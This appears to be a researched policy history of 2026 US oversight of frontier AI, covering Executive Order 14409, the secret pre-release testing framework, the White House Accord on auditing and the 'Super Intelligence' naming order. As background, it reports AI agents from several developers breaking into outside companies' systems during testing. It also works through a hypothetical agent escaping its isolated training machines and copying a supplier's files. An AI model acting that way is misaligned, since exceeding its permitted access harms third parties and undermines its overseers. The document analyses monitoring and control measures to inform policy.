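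Trump's choice of Treasury to run the clearinghouse puzzled many observers. CISA and NIST normally lead this kind of work, and a technology industry source asked Axios what Treasury's "substantive expertise" was. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that Trump might have chosen Treasury because Bessent played a large part in AI policy after Mythos. CSIS agreed and added that the choice showed how important protecting banks was to the White House. Both explanations fit the events of April and are reasons to involve Treasury, but they don't justify putting it in charge of flaws in hospital and utility software. Trump gave only consulting roles to the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which have much of the government's expertise.

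Collecting all this information in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal stores of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be especially useful to them.

### Who decides which models count

In section 3, Trump told Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order contains no score, list of abilities or example.

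A threshold based on hacking ability avoids the main weakness of Biden's computing threshold, but companies lose some predictability. A developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training it, but has to build at least part of the model before anyone can measure its hacking ability. Even then, the developer may not know what level of ability would cross the threshold.

The director of the NSA makes the final decision. The order is slightly unclear about what this covers, because it refers to "such a determination" just after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of a model. On a strict reading, the director decides where the threshold lies. Most commentators, including the law firm writing in the National Law Review (2026), understood that the director also decides whether a particular model has crossed it. On either reading, the director must consult the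 National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department, but does not need their agreement.

NIST is not on that list. The three lead agencies must consult it, through the Commerce Secretary, when they develop the benchmarks and design the framework, but the NSA director can designate a model without consulting it. The National Law Review analysis suggested that the order might provide a voluntary standards framework "through NIST oversight", but the text gives NIST no oversight role. The order does not mention CAISI, but the lead agencies could still ask it to do the testing, since they may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". CAISI's own agreements with companies stayed in force.

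The NSA can handle secret attack methods that CAISI's civilian staff may not be able to see, which is a good reason to involve it. But the agency also collects foreign intelligence, partly by hacking, so it has its own interest in models that are good at hacking. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that a model the NSA has examined in secret has joined one country's intelligence system and has not passed a safety review. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access. Himes may well be right that agencies need to see these models early, but the essay is right that seeing them is different from checking that they are safe for the public. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, but the framework would have to set them.

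CSIS also worried that requiring the lead agencies to consult Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was a sign that politics might outweigh technical knowledge. That may be reading too much into the requirement, because the agencies consult her through the National Cyber Director, whose office deals with these questions every day.

### When the 30 days run

The voluntary framework in section 3(b) lets developers do three things. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure. The framework must protect against leaks, hackers, disloyal insiders and misuse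 of the developer's intellectual property.

Several reports mistakenly described the order's 30 days, or the draft's 90 days, as a period before public release. Defense One, for example, wrote of "30 days of pre-public access". Axios had reported that the draft called for access "at least 90 days before public release", but the leaked text has "up to" 90 days and refers to trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) pointed out the mistake soon after Trump signed the order.

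Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October 2026 and to the public on 30 November. If it grants the full 30 days, the government gets the model on 1 September, a month before these partners and 90 days before the public. Under the May draft, the government could have had the model from 3 July. If the 30 days ran before public release instead, the government would get the model on 31 October, a month after the partners.

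The words "up to" set a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the text. The text also does not specify whether the government has to give up its access on 1 October. If the developer releases to the public without first releasing to the partners, the clause provides no date from which to count. Loring and colleagues concluded that the developer largely controls whether and when the period starts.

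The early-access stage for partners has no time limit either. Just Security warned that the government and a developer could restrict a powerful model to a small group indefinitely, and nothing in the order rules that out. The developer would have to consent, though, and most developers want to sell their models widely, so this is a serious possibility mainly for a model like Mythos, whose maker already prefers to restrict it.

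A government-only period can also delay other testers. When the draft set the period at 90 days, a source told Axios that companies did not know whether they could share a model during that time with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Trump shortened the period in the signed order but did not clarify whether companies could share models with allies during it.

### The licensing clause and the criminal provisions

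Sacks overstated the order's effect when he claimed that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause limits only how officials may read section 3 and leaves their statutory powers alone. Just Security noted that Trump had invoked no statute that could have supported such a regime anyway. Still, a company could cite the clause if an official tried to make the voluntary framework a condition of release.

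In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes while doing so. He named three existing criminal laws, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. He also specifically included using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a crime or other unlawful purpose.

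The section creates no new crime, but Loring and colleagues called it the part of the order "with real teeth" because it is the only one aimed at private conduct. They thought a company whose agent accidentally read a database without permission would probably not be prosecuted, because the computer-intrusion law requires intent and the Supreme Court narrowed its reach in *Van Buren*. They still advised companies to define and record exactly what their agents may access. The section does not target developers whose models are misused by strangers, so it adds little pressure on frontier companies to build better safeguards.

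### The first reactions

Observers disagreed about how much the order mattered. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Lennett. CSIS called it "light-touch" and doubted that it would change companies' behavior, since the main developers already had agreements with CAISI. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as the administration's most significant step toward federal AI oversight. These judgments are compatible, because Trump had previously done so little to oversee AI. The order was less demanding of companies than Biden's mandatory reports, but it was the first time since January 2025 that Trump had directed agencies to examine frontier models before release.

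The developers who responded were mostly pleased. Anthropic called the order "an important step" within hours, and the same day it expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted a short endorsement. Loring and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the order included no penalties and largely adopted an arrangement the companies had already built for themselves. They expected the order to attract developers who test carefully anyway but miss those who compete on speed.

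### Objections to the text, and the replies

The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, although it could have met Biden's broader definition. The White House science office defended the narrow scope, posting that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This addresses the fear that every chatbot would be reviewed, but not the demand that the few most capable models be tested for biological risks too. A better defense is that CAISI could still test for those risks under its own agreements, though the order did nothing to strengthen that work.

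Sacks also claimed that officials had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not small updates such as the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The order contains no such limit. A minor update could cross the threshold if the NSA director sets it low. If the director sets it very high, successive updates could add up to a dangerous model without the government asking to see any of them.

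This is hard to check because the threshold is secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification would let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret, as CAISI does with its private tests, but much weaker reasons to keep the threshold secret. Voters, Congress and smaller developers could learn roughly how capable a model must be to meet it without seeing the questions.

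A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also describes the benchmarks as something companies may use to assess their own models. This helps a company with security-cleared staff, but an outside researcher has no right to an answer.

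The objection about trusted partners is stronger still, because the order does not define the term or set criteria for choosing them, and a company left out has nobody to appeal to. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft overall, accepted that officials could use the selection to favor some companies over others, and that companies left out might be less prepared for new attacks. Just Security argued that the largest developers would gain most, because they would help write the rules and could use the government's approval to keep competitors out. It noted that another law firm, A&O Shearman, was already urging companies to contact agencies early and position themselves for selection.

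The White House replied that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". But this part of the framework is meant to select some partners over others, so the assurance cannot be literally true. Officials could have promised to choose on relevant grounds. The order provides one such ground, that early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but this would not help anyone decide between two banks. The agencies would have to fill this gap in the framework, which remained unpublished.

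Critics on the right also doubted that companies could really refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use open-ended orders to influence other parts of AI development, including what models may say. The worry had some basis in recent events. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, and the law firm Jones Walker says the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April, before any order existed. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

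None of this proves that officials would punish a company for staying out of the framework. Sacks answered that the order rules out licensing and that Trump would not allow an "FDA for AI" to develop. The promise about Trump lasts only as long as his presidency, and it concerns formal licensing, whereas Thierer was worried about informal pressure. Loring and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint, that the government had no power to block a release. Both complaints can be right, because a company that depends on federal contracts may feel unable to refuse a request for access, yet the order gives officials no way to stop the model's release once they have seen it.

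Officials could still use other laws, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such compulsory measures would affect companies' willingness to follow the voluntary policy.

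## July to September 2026: the unpublished framework for testing models before release

Agencies had until 2 July 2026 to finish most of the cybersecurity tasks in Executive Order 14409, and until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said the framework was finished on time, but the administration did not publish it. Most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it.

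### The July deadlines

CISA acted first. On 4 June its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference in Baltimore that the agency would issue a binding directive by the end of that week to carry out the order, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). Directive 26-04 came out on 10 June, a few days later than he had promised but three weeks before the deadline. Civilian agencies must now base how quickly they fix a flaw on how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much a successful attack would let them do. Agencies may put off fixing lower-risk flaws. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair, since a patch does not remove anyone already inside.

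CISA (2026) warned in its announcement that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on systems that lack it. But it did not mention Trump's order, and it presented the directive as an improvement on two older ones. CISA had probably begun the work before June, because eight days is very little time to rewrite patching rules for the whole civilian government. The directive covers only part of what Trump asked CISA to do, since it gives no AI tools to hospitals, banks or utilities.

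On 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, the White House announced Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The clearinghouse may have been running sooner, since the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a system that had "already begun" to take in and rank reports of flaws. Open-source software providers also joined, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Their participation matters because volunteers maintain much of the code that companies and hospitals run. The White House claimed a speed and scale "never seen before", but its announcement did not give the number of flaws received, confirmed or repaired, or name the companies taking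 part.

It is harder to establish whether the Defense Department, the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget carried out their less visible tasks. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) lists these tasks but does not report whether they were done. Officials could have completed all three through internal instructions that outsiders would never see. It is also uncertain whether the government expanded Tech Force hiring by 1 August.

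### A finished text that companies could not copy

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported the same confirmation. Neither article gave details of the framework's contents.

Neither statement covered the classified benchmarking process, which was due the same day. Because that process and the threshold are secret, the agencies may have finished both without announcing it. If they had not, companies had a procedure for submitting covered models but no standard for deciding which models were covered.

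On 4 August officials went through the framework with company staff. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies were largely relying on memory.

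Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the meeting that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details. Both reports could be right if the companies had read an early draft but not the final text, and Axios' September account describes roughly that sequence.

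Officials told the companies on 4 August that the framework would stay private but that they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not done so. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare, and its publication does not appear to have been announced since.

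### What people briefed on the framework described

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, gives the fullest account of the contents. The table compares the order with what Axios' unnamed sources described.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Unnamed sources on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
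| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmarks, and the NSA director makes the final determination | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Protection of the models | The framework must cover leaks, hackers, disloyal insiders and intellectual property | Limits on which staff have access, high-security storage and detailed access logs |
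| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together, on no detailed criteria | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Unlike the order's definition of a covered model, the reported one might include biological dangers, and it excludes open models however well they can hack. Perhaps the framework gives companies a rough guide to when they should approach the government, and the NSA then applies the classified threshold. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". OpenAI and Anthropic can probably work with guidance that vague, but a company slightly behind them cannot easily tell whether officials expect to hear from it, though Axios' sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would be left out.

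Asking for models close to release lets testers examine nearly the same model and safeguards that customers will use. But it also shortens the head start that trusted partners are meant to get, because the government's period comes first. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before launch and the government uses all 30 days, the partners get it on launch day. If the government finishes in 10 days, they have 20 days to look for and repair flaws in their own systems.

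A late handover also means that the government sees a model after the developer has done much of its own testing, and that testing had become dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic then confirmed three breaches by its own models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third large developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

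The final framework contains no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, Axios' sources said in September. Congress had not created one either, and Axios judged that existing state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, a weaker duty than reporting them publicly. Even so, a regulator with a dozen such reports could notice that several developers had made the same mistake.

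### Open models

The framework leaves out open models and, according to Axios' sources, specifies that nothing in it restricts them after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the omission in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese developers have little reason to give the American government their unreleased models. Officials had also considered other measures against them, including the Entity List (an export-control blacklist) and an official advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models.

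Hoefer's argument holds for Chinese developers but not for American companies that publish open models. These companies could volunteer for testing as easily as any other developer, and testing before release matters more for them because they cannot cut off access afterwards the way Anthropic did in June.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the omission could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The boost would probably be small, since those companies would not have submitted to the review anyway and American developers can decline it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested as a motive that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed developers dominating the market than of Chinese competition. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promotes open models, took part in the August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and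 Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios did not report that he had asked for the omission.

### The government's part in individual releases

The government's best-documented interventions in 2026 came before the framework was ready. The first was Commerce's letter of 12 June about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the letter's ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

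In his post announcing the decision, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a Bureau of Industry and Security evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the two models now presented. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who is not allowed to have it. The bureau was therefore considering, at least partly, who could get hold of the models. It is unclear from Lutnick's wording whether anyone in government ran new tests of what the models could do. It is also unclear whether a federal agency had tested Fable 5 before its original launch. Until Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic could not legally restore foreigners' access to the model without a license, so the government clearly influenced its return.

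The government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to Forlini. TechTarget reported that OpenAI had delayed the public release by about two weeks at the government's request, which implies an original date of around 25 June. DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. None of these accounts names the testers or gives the length of the tests, and the delay does not show that testing lasted two weeks. But restricted access for vetted organizations followed by a public launch closely resembles what the order describes. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way.

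On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller specialized model, before its release. Forlini does not report how long officials had access or whether they asked for changes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk, so the framework was presumably written for models like it. Axios' September report on the framework mentions the release but not whether an American agency had tested Astra, for how long, or with what effect. The same questions are open for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the company announced on 30 September, after the August and early September coverage of the framework. Both companies had agreements with CAISI that allowed testing before release, which makes testing plausible in both cases but does not show that it took place.

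No release in this group can therefore be confidently credited to the framework. Officials acted without it in June and early July, when they used export controls to obtain a withdrawal and obtained a delay apparently just by asking.

### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A White House official told Axios that just because the text was not classified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why the text was unpublished.

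There are plausible reasons for not publishing the framework. If the threshold were a published score on known tasks, a developer could train a model to fall just short of it. A hostile government could learn from a published framework which attack methods the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which American models were most worth stealing. Details of where the government keeps unreleased models would help a thief. Companies that submit a model also reveal its abilities and launch date, which competitors would like to know.

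These reasons justify withholding the threshold, the test tasks, the storage arrangements and whatever companies submit, but they hardly apply to the procedure. A hacker gains very little from knowing which office a developer should contact, which agencies take part, how a bank can qualify as a trusted partner, or what officials do when a test reveals a problem. The White House could publish those parts and black out the rest.

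Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not join the voluntary scheme because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

The September letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenched the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made the same case, citing a Semafor report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions. Forlini's sources, however, saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. Open-source developers may have little to submit under a framework that omits their models, but they and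 small security companies might still want to become trusted partners, and they can't prepare applications without knowing the criteria.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had doubted in June that the scheme would be truly voluntary, now called it a "de facto licensing regime". Conner used a similar phrase in his title. The description fits the events of June better than it fits the framework, because none of the framework's reported contents lets officials block a release. But because the text is secret, a company that has only its memory of it will find it hard to object if an official demands more than the framework allows.

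Publishing the rules would let outsiders judge whether the government treats developers alike, and publishing test results would let them judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Publishing results is more likely to help an attacker, but officials can reduce that risk by waiting until the developer has fixed the problem. The September letter asked only for the rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objected that the public would never learn the reasoning behind the outcome of any evaluation. By then it was uncertain whether CAISI would continue to release test results, because officials had told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

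### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, proposed two changes that would leave the threshold secret. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, starts from the fact that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the process cannot catch a mistake in either the standard or the decisions.

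Liu's first proposal is that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are laboratories that outside institutions run for the government under long-term contracts. She names four organizations that run suitable centers, including MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose Lincoln Laboratory already works on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. The centers have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the program through which the government authorizes cloud services.

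The laboratories would be independent of OpenAI and Google but much less so of the Defense Department, which contains the NSA and pays for much of their work. They would be well placed to find a faulty benchmark, but less likely to tell the NSA director that the threshold had been misplaced for political reasons. The government has at most 30 days, and Liu concedes that an extra assessor would use up time and money. The agencies could avoid most of the delay by having the laboratories check the benchmarks before any developer submits a model.

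Her second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organization's function. For example, a rule might admit companies that maintain software used in many hospitals and can repair it within a set number of days. Publishing criteria would be cheaper than the first proposal and could reveal almost nothing to an attacker. It would also give an excluded company a specific rule to cite in a complaint.

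## September to December 2026: the White House Accord, the "Super Intelligence" order and the new task force

While the voluntary framework stayed secret, companies kept disclosing that their AI agents had got into other organizations' systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face was the best-known case, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported others. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was by then the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

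Trump did not want a slowdown, arguing that it could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The law enforcement argument does not fit these incidents well, because the agents were running in their own developers' tests and training. On 29 September, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House, and six of them signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him.

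### What the six companies promised

The one-page Accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all accepted Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, and Microsoft already had a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, though neither was among the five developers with such agreements in May.

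Each signatory promised four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as it intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
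- **An internal team.** These staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An "independent external auditor or evaluator".** This outsider assesses whether the same controls and monitoring are working as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal and outside checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

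The outside auditor and the board committee partly fill a gap in Biden's commitments, which did not specify who would audit the companies. The Accord is weaker in other respects. It omits the companies' 2023 promises to publish a report on each significant new model and to work toward sharing information about risks with the government.

The Accord also leaves most practical questions to the companies. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but the Accord itself sets none. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see.

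The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An evaluator might test whether a model can be made to misbehave without learning how the company handles alarms, while an auditor might inspect the alarm records without testing the model. A company can satisfy the wording by hiring either one, but a thorough check would need both, because several of the 2026 incidents involved both a capable model and poor containment.

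The promise to monitor models during deployment is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what other people do with their copies. The quoted text does not address this.

The Accord is not legally enforceable and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. But the signatories declared that they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and acknowledged that it might make sense over time to turn the four steps into law.

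### One failure, layer by layer

Suppose a developer is training an agent to fix software bugs on computers that should have no internet connection, but one of them is misconfigured. The agent reaches the internet through that machine, enters a software supplier's server, copies some files and continues its task.

The developer's monitoring may catch this, but the alert would arrive among thousands of others, most of them harmless, and an engineer who mistakes it for ordinary test traffic would close it. The response could end there, because the other three layers depend on somebody noticing that the first one failed.

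Suppose the internal team reviews a sample of closed alerts a week later and finds this one. The team disconnects the machine, deletes the copied files and changes the procedure for setting up new machines. It has then done its job under the Accord, which is to see that problems get fixed. The Accord does not require the team to tell the supplier.

The outside auditor visits some months later. If the contract covers only whether the monitoring works now, the auditor may test the repaired system, find that it works, and never hear about the supplier's server. With access to the full incident records, the auditor would probably find the case and report it to the board committee. The committee would ask managers whether they had dealt with the cause, and the managers would truthfully answer that they had.

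In this last version, all the later layers have worked, but no one in the government has learned that an AI agent broke into another company. Officials might still hear of it if the supplier discovered the intrusion and went to the police, or if the developer volunteered the information. A state incident-reporting law might also apply, though Axios had judged that existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The Accord does not itself create a way for the company to report to a federal agency.

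### Self-policing and its critics

Trump presented the lack of legal force as a virtue. According to Basu, he compared the Accord to "a constitution", called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Huang, sitting beside Trump, said that "safety is how trust is earned".

Zuckerberg gave the fullest defense from a company. He called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of audit, and thought this should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. He was partly right. A developer can see its own agents' activity as it happens and stop them within minutes, which no federal agency could do, so any oversight system has to begin with controls inside the company.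 Getting six competitors to accept outside auditors was also new in federal policy.

Amodei signed as well but stressed to reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

The events at OpenAI are a good test of the design. If the New York Times account is right, staff had recognized a danger and executives had set their warnings aside, so more internal checkers would not have helped much unless they could report to someone above the executives. The board committee could give them that route, which makes it potentially the most useful of the four layers, but its value depends on who sits on it. The Accord calls for an "independent" committee without defining the word, and at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors.

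The main objection to self-policing under the Accord is that nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking whether they keep their promises. The internal team checks the controls, the auditor checks them again, and the committee oversees both, but the company employs or pays all of them. If a company never appointed an auditor, no federal official would have a duty to find out. Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

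Officials followed up on Thursday 3 December, when members of the administration's new AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. This list has SpaceX where the Accord has xAI. The date comes from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report that gives the dates in the White House's statement.

| Step | Date | Wording in the statement |
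|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Signatories "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Companies "will aim" |

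These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. Outsiders will be able to tell, for instance, whether a company has announced its process by the end of the year. But the standards are internal, so six auditors could each apply a different set. The companies also have until a month after hiring their auditors to finish those standards. A committee of each company's own board is to review its compliance, which was the critics' original objection.

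In the statement, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and payments, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This suggests they were discussing technical dangers as well as paperwork. The Reuters report does not explain how the government reached its conclusion.

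The government can also influence some of these companies as their customer. On the day of the signing, Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask about federal services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. An agency can write audit and incident-reporting duties into a contract and refuse to pay a supplier that ignores them. But those duties would usually cover only the service the agency is buying, not a model the supplier is still training.

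### The order on the term "Super Intelligence"

A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". He told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, to the extent the law allows. Older rules, contracts and orders may keep the old terms. The Commerce Department's testing institute took its current name, CAISSI, that autumn.

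A week earlier, Trump had complained to the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". In the order he argued that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence. Others saw the new name as an attempt to make an unpopular technology more attractive. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of people preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent opposed a new data center in their community. The new name did not catch on quickly. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites a poll in which 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

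For now, the change has almost no legal effect. Section 3(a) of the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same definition that the U.S. Code already gives artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so it includes email filters as well as frontier models. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, but the order does not use the term that way.

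The new definition Trump requested could matter more. Under section 3(b), his assistant for science and technology had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining the term. The draft was to reflect the capabilities praised at the start of the order and come with an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. If Congress replaced the broad definition with one that fits only the most advanced systems, laws that rely on the old definition would apply to fewer products unless Congress also amended them. Crowell & Moring advised businesses to watch for such a change.

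The draft does not appear to have become public by early December. The assistant may still have met the deadline, because the order requires the assistant to submit the language to the president but does not require its publication.

On 28 November, Trump wrote about the term on social media but did not mention the draft. He complained that a Fox News host kept saying "artificial" and claimed that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes the post. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

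The SEC regulates what public companies tell investors, so it could not make the whole country adopt the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the agency's options. SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, including an analysis of what the switch would cost companies. A company could challenge that rule in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

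### The Super Intelligence Force

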